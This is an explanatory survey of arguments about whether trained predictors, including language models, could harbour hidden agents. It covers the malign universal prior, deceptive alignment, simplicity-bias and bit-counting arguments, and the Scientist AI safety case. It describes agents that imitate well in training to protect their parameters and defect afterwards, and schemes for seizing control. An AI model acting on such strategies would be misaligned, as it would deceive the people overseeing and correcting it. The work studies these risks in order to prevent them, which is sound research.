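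The inhabitants' influence depends on the lengths of the two programs. Both programs have to single out the camera, but the inhabitants choose only among streams that feed important decisions. If one stream in a quadrillion does, this saves them log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits. But their program needs additional bits to describe their universe and where to read from it, and to account for the chance that they try this at all. In a comment on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano noted that a chance of only 1 percent would add about 7 bits. With 40 additional bits in total, the inhabitants' program would outweigh the plain one by 2^10, or about a thousand to one, while with 60 the plain program would outweigh theirs by the same factor. Christiano thought the inhabitants would probably have the largest share of the weight wherever the prediction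 mattered for a decision.

Cohen and Hutter reply by proposing a third program, which samples directly from the important and exploitable data streams. It makes the same saving without simulating a civilization that uses resources on a scheme whose results it can never see. They argue that this program is much simpler than Christiano's, and that if it weren't, we should also believe that a demon is producing our own experiences. Their reply depends on a program being able to describe "important and exploitable" directly in fewer bits than it takes to describe a universe whose inhabitants work out which streams qualify. Christiano had argued the reverse, on the grounds that the simplest universes have shorter descriptions than even a simple interpreter for the predictor's own programming language.

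Cohen also objected that the inhabitants can't see what the program reads. In Cohen's example, 80 instructions control the output and each has three possible settings, so the inhabitants face 3^80 possibilities (about 10^38) with no evidence about which is correct. Christiano accepted the arithmetic but thought the inhabitants could ignore the possibilities they couldn't influence and write the same message in many places, such as in star-sized clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events in their universe. To win, they only have to be easier to read from than a random camera on Earth, which wasn't built for such a program to read.

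Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was skeptical at first but came to find the argument partly convincing. A universal predictor assigns low probability to running on a computer, and so to its data coming from a machine built to make decisions. Hypotheses with inhabitants who target decision-makers can explain such data, which gives them an advantage. But Wyeth notes that the inhabitants would need many things, including enough computing power, a strong wish to influence other universes, and fairly fast evolution, since specifying a very late time also takes bits. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not dangerous in practice. Nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants, strictly speaking, couldn't use it or simulate anyone who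 does.

A language model can't simulate a universe to predict a token, because it does a fixed amount of computation. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build. Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a more realistic predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. One pointed out that its total loss exceeds any efficient program's by at most that program's length in bits. Another replied that an agent could stay within this limit and wait as long as it wanted before making a false prediction, and offered about $400 for a post explaining why such limits would rule out agents. The second commenter seems right, because if the efficient program is a billion bits long, the limit allows about a billion false predictions that each raise a token's probability from 1 to 50 percent.

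### The general case for imitators

Cohen and Hutter try to rebut six arguments, including Christiano's, in a November 2025 article in AI Magazine. The article covers learners trained to imitate people, including networks trained to predict human text. Cohen and Hutter conclude that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. This conclusion is narrower than that of the argument from cost, since it could be true even if some imitators contained agents.

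Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas training pushes it to be indistinguishable from one. They conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to act this way needs a careful argument for every step.

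When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's manuscript on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, a commenter named Matthew accepted the conclusion but called the argument weak. He said humans have never taken total control because they couldn't, which doesn't show that they wouldn't if they could. He thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't become powerful enough. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more resources well before that point, and that an imitator would too. Matthew doubted it. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it.

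That exchange concerns the people an imitator simulates. For an inner agent, the weak step in the argument is inferring later behavior from training. A network that seized power after training would be a terrible imitation of a human, but the training loss measures only its predictions of the training text.

Two of the six arguments don't involve a hidden subroutine. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to optimize. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of X, so the data rule this out. They say Krueger uses "competence" in two senses. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a model concludes that it is continuing a tale about an AI that takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how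 to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author wouldn't contain a plan that works.

Their conclusion also doesn't extend to most chatbots. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model, and shows that this restraint can fail. In a forum debate about a safety proposal that relied on the article, a critic argued that developers would have to go beyond imitation, because a pure imitator can't keep learning over weeks and months as people do. If they added a learning method with a different objective, the safety argument would no longer apply. For example, a Pac-Man player that had learned from people who were nice to the ghosts would soon stop being nice if further training rewarded it for its score.

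### The subroutine that directs attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that even a predictor could be dangerous. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, a very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, and it does so with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources, so the subroutine that directs attention will notice this and try to take control.

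Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would probably never learn that it can affect the world. They compare two models it could have of what its choices affect. In the narrow model, a choice affects only the computation that produces the current prediction, and nothing afterwards matters. In the broad model, a choice also affects a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything the subroutine has observed, because engineers build computers so that a running program affects nothing outside before it produces an output. A computation might in principle disturb the hardware in a way that affects the outside world, but this is very unlikely to happen by accident, and a subroutine with the narrow model has no reason to try it. Since the narrow model is much simpler, the subroutine should adopt it.

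Cohen and Hutter also answer the objection that the broad model might need nothing extra, because the network must already know a lot about Earth, including its computers, to predict people well. They argue that an agent has to compare actions, most of which it will never take, while a description of Earth contains only what actually happens there. To work out what its other actions would lead to, the agent also needs a rule that connects each possible choice to the state of one particular computer, and this rule makes the broad model more complex.

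The reply assumes that the subroutine prefers simple models and that it cares only about the current prediction. Yudkowsky grants the second assumption in his argument, so the reply works well against it. An agent with a long-term goal would have a use for the broad model and could accept some extra complexity to get it. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how much complexity the connecting rule adds. The rule might add fairly little in a network that has learned in detail how language models run and what people do with their outputs.

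### The subroutine that plans

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky observed that a system that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter complete the argument by adding that the reasoning subroutine will discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will do so.

Their first objection is to the kind of reasoning being simulated. Human planning is good but a bit lazy, and simulating it helps to predict people. But no one has shown that simulating a different kind of planning, one that would use every available resource to reach a goal, helps to predict anything on Earth.

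They also object that producing a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. Even a perfect list of keystrokes won't produce any computers unless something executes it. Returning the plan would also carry it out only if the available actions were writing values into the memory locations where the subroutine puts its answer, and predicting a human never requires planning with those actions.

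This reply assumes that the network uses the planner only to work out what a person would do. Yudkowsky's observation gives no reason to doubt this, so the reply refutes the claim that a takeover follows from the ability to plan. But it doesn't rule out later training connecting the planner to the outputs, which is the repurposing that Hubinger and colleagues worry about. Planning and acting are also less separate in a language model than in the keystroke example, because the text a simulated person writes is the model's output. If developers connect that output to a real email account, the emails get sent, and the danger would then come from the simulated character rather than an inner agent.

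### The subagent that approves the predictions

Cohen and Hutter's reply to the deceptive alignment argument comes closest to the argument that an inner agent would increase a predictor's loss. They imagine a network in which a subagent receives each text and controls the output. The subagent believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates well during training to protect its parameters and pursues its own goal afterwards.

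They first point out that the 2019 paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions have consequences, so the examples don't support the same conclusion about imitators. They also argue that the subagent's beliefs wouldn't arise naturally, because it can do its job while treating the world as ending when the computation ends. No fact about physics determines which later network counts as "itself", and a planner can act effectively without a view on the matter.

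This assumes that such beliefs don't help with prediction, but the 2023 paper lists several ways they help a little. The point about identity seems weaker. According to the 2019 paper, the agent needs only to learn how updates affect later networks and to care what those networks bring about, and it doesn't need to believe that it persists.

Their other main objection is that the subagent couldn't protect its parameters from training. Some part of the network has to compute how a human would continue the text, and Cohen and Hutter call this part the subimitator. During training, the subagent only has to run the subimitator and approve its answer every time. They write that a rock could do that. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions or plausible alternatives. The subagent can't prevent this, because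 its only real choice is whether to approve. Withholding approval would raise the loss and lead to larger changes, and approving gives it no control over how the gradient adjusts its many parameters.

The subagent and the subimitator might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training stops including recordings, the network gradually gets worse at naming artists, because the shared parameters keep adapting to pictures. They expect the parameters' role in the subagent to degrade in the same way. They don't consider this argument conclusive and say it depends on the network's design.

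It also depends on the gradient being large enough to matter. Suppose the network gives the subimitator's answer a weight g and some alternative the weight 1 − g, where g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the subagent's parameters determine z. The slope of g with respect to z is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. As the subagent approves more firmly, the gradient through its approval gets weaker, and the remaining gradient pushes it to approve even more firmly. Pressure to remove the subagent must come from elsewhere, such as a better use for its parameters or a penalty on their size.

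Hubinger and colleagues allowed for such pressure in 2019, since their crystallized goal is protected only from forces that act through the outputs. But they thought that looking for chances to defect might take little computation compared with doing a difficult task. They also suggested that a network wasting computation this way could be at a local optimum, where gradient descent has no clear path to a better network that lacks the agent.

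## Whether an agent or a plain predictor is simpler to specify

If a plain predictor and an instrumental predictor give every token in the training text the same probability, their prediction losses are equal, so the loss can't determine which of them training produces. The outcome might depend on simplicity bias, the tendency of a training method to find functions with short descriptions before others that fit equally well. Researchers have used this bias to argue for both outcomes.

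### What "simple" means

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what "simple" means. It could mean that the network's algorithm would take little code to write in a language such as Python, or that the network uses few parameters to run it. Some people use "simple" to mean "likely in advance", so that "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. In this sense, "training favors simple models" means only that training favors the models it is likely to produce.

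Most of the arguments use code length, which depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other by using an interpreter, so the length of the shortest program for a task differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits. Carlsmith doubts that one can always ignore this constant here, as theorists often do. An interpreter might take thousands of bits, while the difference between an agent and a predictor might be a few dozen. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls dependence on the language the main limitation of the theory, since one could choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

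### The argument that agents are simpler

Hubinger presented the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In Carlsmith's summary, Hubinger's toy analysis divides a model's description into three parts:

length of the model = length of the world model + length of the optimization procedure + length of the goal.

Every model that performs well needs a good world model, and the analysis assumes that these models also share the same optimization procedure, so they differ only in their goals.

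The talk compares three kinds of model to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. A model could store the intended goal in full, like Jesus Christ, who already has the Bible's values. It could store a pointer to where its world model describes that goal, like Martin Luther, who wants to do what the Bible says and studies it to find out. Or it could have an unrelated goal and work out at run time that it should do what training rewards, like Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

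If the intended goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences, storing it in full takes many bits. A pointer to the goal is shorter but can easily be wrong. Hubinger's example is a duckling that assumes the first thing it sees is its mother, which is wrong if a person raised it. An unrelated goal can be arbitrarily short. Suppose the full goal takes 10,000 bits, a reliable pointer takes 200, and "make paperclips" takes 30. The agent that wants paperclips then has the shortest description by 170 bits.

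This saving depends on counting the instructions for a calculation and ignoring how many steps it takes. If the agent's reasoning needs few instructions, it adds little to the description, however long it runs. But each step in a transformer happens in some layer and uses that layer's parameters, so Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to defect might take extra parameters as well as time. An agent could therefore be the shortest program but not the smallest circuit.

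### Why the prediction goal is short too

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that this case is much weaker for a network trained only on prediction. Predicting text is hard almost entirely because it requires modeling the world, which both kinds of model have to do. Given a good world model, the goal of minimizing prediction loss should be "almost trivial to encode". If encoding that goal also takes 30 bits in the example above, the agent's advantage disappears.

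They claim only that the prediction goal can compete with the simplest long-term goals, not that it is shorter. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger had already guessed that pre-training would not produce deceptive models, because its objective is so simple, but he added that prediction "can still be quite complex". Carlsmith doesn't see why next-token prediction error should be much simpler than a goal such as getting reward in the current training episode. If it isn't much simpler, the reply would apply to much more than pre-training.

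A plain predictor may not need to represent a goal. The toy analysis gives every model a place for one, but a network could just compute an estimate and output it. An agent would then have the longer description, because it needs a goal as well as the same estimate, unless the goal replaces something the predictor would otherwise have to store.

The reply also weakens once developers train the network to be a helpful assistant. A prompt that asks for a helpful character describes that character in the input, whereas reinforcement learning makes the network store the description in its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that storing it could take more bits than specifying an agent with a simple goal that infers what its trainers want.

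### Specifying the data stream

Hubinger and colleagues then raise a complication for their own reply. To predict text, a language model has to model both the world and how the world produces the text in its data. They compare this to predicting what a vault's security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the correct prediction is a picture of the diamond, so the predictor has to model the camera as well as the vault. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write things online and developers then collect, filter and tokenize that writing.

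Suppose developers collect pages from a list of websites between 2015 and 2022. After training, someone gives the model the opening of a news article dated 2031. At least three rules for continuing it fit all the training text:

- Write what those websites would show in 2031.
- Write what a page from 2015 to 2022 would say if it carried a date of 2031, which probably makes it fiction.
- Write whatever the training computer's data file would contain, including anything an intruder might have put there.

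The rules give the same predictions on every training document but can differ on this one. A predictor must follow one of them. If there were eight such rules, all equally easy to describe, specifying one would take three bits.

An agent doesn't have to store any of these rules. Its general knowledge of the world can include how the developers collected the data, and it can decide at run time which continuation best serves its goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the shortest description of a rule that looks right on all the training data.

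But the agent also needs a camera, since it has to judge how well any possible state of the world satisfies its goal. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, needs a rule for whether bent or simulated ones count. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the comparison depends mainly on which camera is simpler to describe, and no one knows how to measure the simplicity of either. They suggest that developers could simplify the predictor's camera by collecting data as simply as possible. Developers could also train a separate model to turn information about the world into the text that the collection process would record, which would leave the main predictor with a simpler camera.

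This complication may favor agents less than it seems to. The three rules fit the training text equally well, so simplicity bias would favor the shortest, whether or not the developers intended it. Hubinger and colleagues think that the simplest predictor probably considers every possible data stream and infers which one it is seeing. This is still a plain predictor, because it only estimates what comes next. It isn't necessarily safe, since it would also consider streams that someone else is simulating, including those from the inhabitants in Christiano's argument about universal predictors. Ruling these out takes additional bits, so an agent might be simpler to specify than this safer predictor.

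### How much a shorter goal can save

Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be tiny. A schemer can have any of many goals, so training could pick one that is easy to specify. The saving is limited, though, because the network already has the relevant concepts and only needs to point to one of them. In Carlsmith's example, "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, may be harder to learn than "pleasure", but a network that has learned both doesn't obviously need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi.

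One could imagine a network that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. "Pleasure" might be entry 15 and "wabi-sabi" entry 125,355, so pointing to "wabi-sabi" takes more digits. To see how large the difference could get, Carlsmith supposes that a network has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label. If the predictor's goal has a label of average length and each bit takes one parameter, even an agent whose goal needed no label would save only about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion in a trillion-parameter model.

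Carlsmith finds one reason to expect simplicity to matter most convincing, which is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, freeing 50 parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model would lower its loss by only about 0.00000000002 nats per token, though no one has tested the formula on differences anywhere near this small.

Carlsmith also finds the argument's prediction implausible. If training selects strongly for short goals, and the path the network takes doesn't matter, we should expect agents with the shortest possible long-term goal. That might be "maximize hydrogen", even if hydrogen never mattered in training. One could reply that goals related to the training task are easier for a network to adopt, but that would also favor the prediction goal. Strong selection for short goals would also keep changing an agent's goal after it had started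 to predict well on purpose. An agent that knew this would have less reason to predict well, since doing so would not preserve its goal.

### Exchanging bits for nats

For an ideal Bayesian learner, we can calculate how much loss a shorter description makes up for. Since a bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight and a nat of loss divides it by about 2.72, comparing an agent with a plain predictor gives

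ln(odds of agent to predictor) = 0.693 × (bits the agent saves) − (extra nats of loss the agent adds).

If the agent takes 20 fewer bits to specify than the plain predictor, it starts with odds of 2^20, or about a million to one, in its favor. About 14 nats of extra loss, summed over the whole training set, would cancel this advantage, since 20 bits × 0.693 nats per bit = 13.9 nats.

| Bits saved | Starting odds | Total extra loss that cancels them (nats) | The same, averaged over ten trillion tokens (trillionths of a nat) | Departures that add this much loss |
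|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million to 1 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 22 |
| 50 | 10^15 to 1 | 34.7 | 3.5 | 54 |
| 100 | 10^30 to 1 | 69.3 | 6.9 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 10^3,010 to 1 | 6,931 | 693 | 10,900 |

The last column counts departures that raise a token's probability from 1 to 50 percent. An agent with a 20-bit advantage could make only about 22 of them during the training run before losing that advantage. The loss of capacity would matter even more. The earlier estimate for an agent that displaces a single concept was 280,000 nats, so a learner comparing networks of equal size would select the plain predictor unless the agent's description were about 400,000 bits shorter.

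For the ideal learner, the length of the goal's description matters only when the losses are almost exactly equal. Two unrelated networks would almost never have losses within a trillionth of a nat per token of each other. But a predictor and a copy of it that contains an idle agent could have exactly the same loss if the agent displaced nothing useful. The one with the shorter description would then keep its advantage however long training continued.

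The calculation works because an ideal learner starts with explicit weights and multiplies them by probabilities. Gradient descent does neither, and no one has shown that one bit of description is equivalent to 0.693 nats of loss there. Its starting point does seem to favor simple functions. Carlsmith mentions experiments in which randomly chosen parameters produced simpler functions more often than complex ones, though he hasn't examined them in depth. These experiments still don't establish how much loss one bit of description corresponds to.

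*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a formula for real transformers that weighs loss against complexity as a Bayesian would, with two adjustments. Because a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training, the formula converts the network's updates into the number of updates an idealized Bayesian learner would need for the same improvement. It also raises each predictor's complexity to a power β, to account for how hard that predictor is for a transformer to implement.

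The second adjustment could greatly change the calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the plain predictor takes 1,000,020. If β is 1, the agent's advantage is 20. If β is 0.5, the two complexities become 1,000 and 1,000.01, and the advantage shrinks to 0.01. If β is 1.1, it grows to about 88. These values of β are only illustrations, but the advantage varies so much between them that the million-to-one odds may not apply to gradient descent even roughly.

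### Optimal planning and human planning

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* applies the simplicity argument to the behavior a model learns to imitate. People plan, so a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should learn to represent something like their planning, though it probably won't get every detail right. A person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only so much of something. The learner might infer a planner without these limits, which would be shorter to describe but more dangerous.

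Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. According to the post, small imitation errors may be harmless, the solution may look very different if the learner can't see what the person knew, and developers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

Leaving a human limitation out of a model saves bits but can add loss. Suppose describing the limitation takes 1,000 bits, which is worth 693 nats to an ideal learner. If leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.001 nats on each token it affects, the saving is gone after 693,000 such tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains plenty of evidence about ordinary human laziness and error. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument without numbers. A predictor has to explain the whole dataset, they say, so even if some human actions happen to be optimal, a model that switches between human planning in most contexts and optimal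 planning in a few would be oddly cumbersome. They also argue that if optimal planning is a small edit away from the truth, a good learning algorithm will probably make that edit rather than settle on optimal planning, because the edit improves its predictions.

Krueger's argument works better for limitations that the training text doesn't reveal. If no document shows what people would do with a power no one has ever had, a description that omits their restraint in that situation predicts the training text just as well. However, a general description of human motives might cover the new situation without any extra bits.

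Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. They take any hypothesis about human behavior and construct a second one that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before. After the event, the second hypothesis follows a nearly optimal policy for a given utility function, which it finds by search. Its program is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d.

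Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, E is the event, and c is a number the search needs to test whether a policy is good enough. The constant d covers the code for the search and a few conditional statements. Until E happens, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, however much data the learner receives. If Δ is 60 bits, this factor is about one part in 10^18.

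In this construction the agent-like hypothesis takes extra bits, so the theorem doesn't show that it is more likely than the human one. A pure imitator would hardly ever act on it. Cohen and colleagues are concerned about later reinforcement learning, when developers penalize a model for moving away from the imitator. The total penalty for switching to the nearly optimal policy is at most roughly Δ, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. In a test with the language model Mixtral, the base model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors, and a reinforcement-learning agent exploited this with bad but not catastrophic results. The test did not check whether nearly optimal policies are simple.

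### What trained networks favor

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks trade simplicity against accuracy as the bit calculation suggests. They assume that a learner minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. A more complex model should then win once

number of examples > (extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per example).

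If a model takes 1,000 more bits to specify but reduces prediction loss by 0.01 bits per example, the switch to it should happen at 100,000 examples. If it doesn't reduce the loss at all, the switch never happens.

Small networks were trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, using images that also contained a second clue. In one version, the clue was the digit's color, which was simpler but less reliable than its shape. Networks relied on color until they had enough data to make learning the shapes worthwhile. In another version, the clue was a pattern in the last column of pixels, which was very reliable but harder to use because a network had to memorize many patterns. Networks used the shapes first and switched to the patterns when they had more data. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks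 switched gradually where the theory predicts a sudden change.

This supports the idea that simplicity decides between models that predict equally well, at least for small image networks. But Marty and colleagues measure simplicity by how quickly a network learns. They add up the excess loss before the network has learned the clue, and count that as the bits in the model. A goal can be short to write down but slow or impossible for a network to learn. "Make paperclips" is only two words, but if it never improves a prediction, nothing in the training text would lead a network to learn it.

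Other studies also find that networks favor simple patterns. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), earlier studies found that transformers typically learn interactions among a few inputs before those among many, and that larger networks often show this preference for simplicity too. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested transformers on sequences that either a simple or a more complex type of rule could explain. The transformers inferred the simple type when it was enough, and GPT-4 showed a similar preference on logic problems.

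*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* connects the bias to code length more directly. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's parameters, and weight decay pushes it down. The paper shows that minimizing this norm amounts to a very strong preference for short programs. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the norm to the size of a binary circuit. An instrumental predictor could have a short program but a large circuit, because a circuit needs gates for every step of the agent's reasoning.

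These experiments test which patterns in the data a network learns, and none of them compares an agent with a plain predictor. Carlsmith points out that a preference for simple patterns may not extend to goals. Training methods may favor simple explanations because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, which makes such explanations more accurate. A network's own goal doesn't describe anything in the world, so a simpler goal isn't more accurate.

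## Counting the dangerous predictors at a given level of loss

Many networks have nearly the same prediction loss. If only a tiny share of them were dangerous, training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous one unless something steered it that way. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues base their 2026 safety case for the Scientist AI on this idea. The Scientist AI is a predictor under development at LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the chance of training a dangerous predictor "extremely small" under stated conditions. It adds that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

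### The target of training

The Scientist AI answers questions about statements instead of predicting tokens. Given a statement x, it outputs the probability that another statement y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that favors short descriptions, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations. The posterior is the answer an ideal Bayesian learner would give after updating P₀ on Dₙ. The training objective J is zero for a predictor that matches the posterior on every question and positive for any other, so it works like the divergence term of the prediction loss, without the entropy term. No one can compute the posterior exactly, so real training could only approach it.

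People write many false things, so developers first turn each text into a true record. "The Earth is flat", for example, becomes a record that a certain website made this claim in 2025. Developers enter only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs as plain facts. When the predictor has to account for a claim, a second model called the Explainer generates possible reasons for it, one of which must be that the claim is true. The predictor therefore has to estimate whether unchecked claims are true, and users can later ask for that estimate directly.

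An ordinary language model has none of this. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast, Bengio said that the guarantees require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model on the new objective would lose them, although Bengio hopes it would still make the model more honest. But the counting argument refers only to predictors and their losses, so it might also work for next-token prediction.

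### No reward for consequences

Consequence-invariance, the paper's rule that training must ignore a prediction's effects, also prevents developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by how well each one's forecasts turned out after release. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

Formally, the rule is a symmetry condition. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and it moves right with exactly the probability that the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so no test of accuracy would penalize a predictor for choosing one over another. The predictor could therefore steer the marker toward position 10 by forecasting a right step with 75 percent probability whenever the marker was left of 10, and with 25 percent probability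 whenever it was right of 10.

If swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions alike, so its forecasts of a right step at positions 5 and −5 must add up to 100 percent. The steering predictor gives 75 percent at both, which violates this condition. However, a predictor that pulled the marker toward position 0 would satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper requires this symmetry of the training process rather than of every half-trained network, because ordinary errors can be lopsided too.

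LawZero's non-technical overview in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a path between two points without agency. It starts at a random network, which is too incoherent to have a goal, and heads towards the posterior, which has no preferences. The difficulty is keeping the network from picking up a goal on the way. Part of their method is to ask the predictor how likely an event would be if it gave each of several answers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

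### The theorem and its proof

Designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. It withholds the answer if the estimated increase is at least a set threshold. For example, a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.2 percent raises the log-odds by 0.69. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, compared with withholding every answer. The probabilities for this judgment come from the posterior.

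The paper divides predictors into loss bands of equal width and defines two quantities.

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, when the network's parameters are random.
- C is the most by which training multiplies that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. To prove it, let w(b) be the probability that the network is in band b at that step, s(b) the share of dangerous predictors in the band at that step, and s₀(b) the share at initialization. Then

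probability of a dangerous predictor = Σ w(b) · s(b) ≤ Σ w(b) · C · s₀(b) ≤ C · R · Σ w(b) = C · R.

The first inequality uses the definition of C, the second uses the definition of R, and the last step holds because the w(b) add up to one. If, in each band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

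The proof doesn't depend on what "dangerous" means, so it would work equally well for the ability to play chess. It also places almost no limit on C. In a run with finitely many steps and bands, C is just the largest ratio that occurs. If R were 10^−20,000 and C were 10^20,000, the theorem would still hold, but it would allow the probability of a dangerous predictor to be 1. The case for safety therefore depends on the claim that R is tiny and C is modest. Bengio and colleagues argue for both and accept that no one can compute either in practice.

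They also have to assume that the posterior is safe to use with the guardrail, because many individually acceptable answers could have a large combined effect. If 10,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.001 and the effects added, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Without this assumption, predictors very close to the posterior could be dangerous too, and R could be close to 1.

### Ten thousand errors

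The paper's example of a tiny share involves a guardrail that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming one healthy user takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly approves, and that H requires harm to 100 users. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of them, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

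0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues present this as an independence heuristic. They note that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the game of Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Bengio concludes from this that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

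But a network's errors are not independent, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Addition shows how much this can matter. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A random guess at the last two digits of a sum is right 1 percent of the time, so independent guesses would get all 10,000 right with probability 10^−20,000, while a one-line rule for addition gets them all right.

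The paper doesn't calculate how much a shared mechanism would change its figure, but we can estimate this roughly by measuring the mechanism in bits, where each bit halves the share of predictors in the band that have it. A share of 10^−20,000 corresponds to 20,000 × log₂ 10, or about 66,000 bits (8 kilobytes). If one mechanism could produce all 10,000 errors and took fewer bits than this to specify, dangerous predictors would be more common than the heuristic implies. With a mechanism of 10,000 bits, their share would be about 10^−3,010.

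The mechanism might amount to "report a low risk whenever the question concerns this kind of harm". If a predictor already represents the harm in order to answer questions about it, it might need little more than a connection from that concept to its output. The number of victims hardly affects the size of such a mechanism, even though the heuristic gives 10^−40,000 for 200 users instead of 100.

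### Comparing predictors with equal loss

A share as small as 10^−3,010 is not reassuring by itself, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare at initialization. If specifying an accurate one takes a billion bits, only one random network in 2^1,000,000,000 is accurate, a far smaller share than 10^−20,000. Training is designed to find accurate networks despite their rarity, so we can learn little from how rare dangerous predictors are among all random networks. The relevant figure is the ratio of dangerous to harmless predictors among those that are equally accurate.

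This ratio depends on how many more bits a dangerous predictor takes than a harmless one with the same loss.

| Additional bits for a dangerous predictor | Dangerous predictors for each harmless one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−301 |
| 20 | One millionth |
| 0 | 1 |
| −20 | 1 million |

In the last row, R is close to 1 and the theorem gives no information. The simplicity arguments didn't settle whether the number of additional bits is positive or negative, so counting by loss band doesn't avoid that dispute.

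The bands separate the two kinds of predictor only if dangerous errors noticeably raise the loss, and rare errors barely change it because it is an average. The paper therefore requires safety questions to make up at least a fixed share of training. Errors on these questions then raise the loss more, but 10,000 errors could still be a tiny fraction of all the safety questions one could ask.

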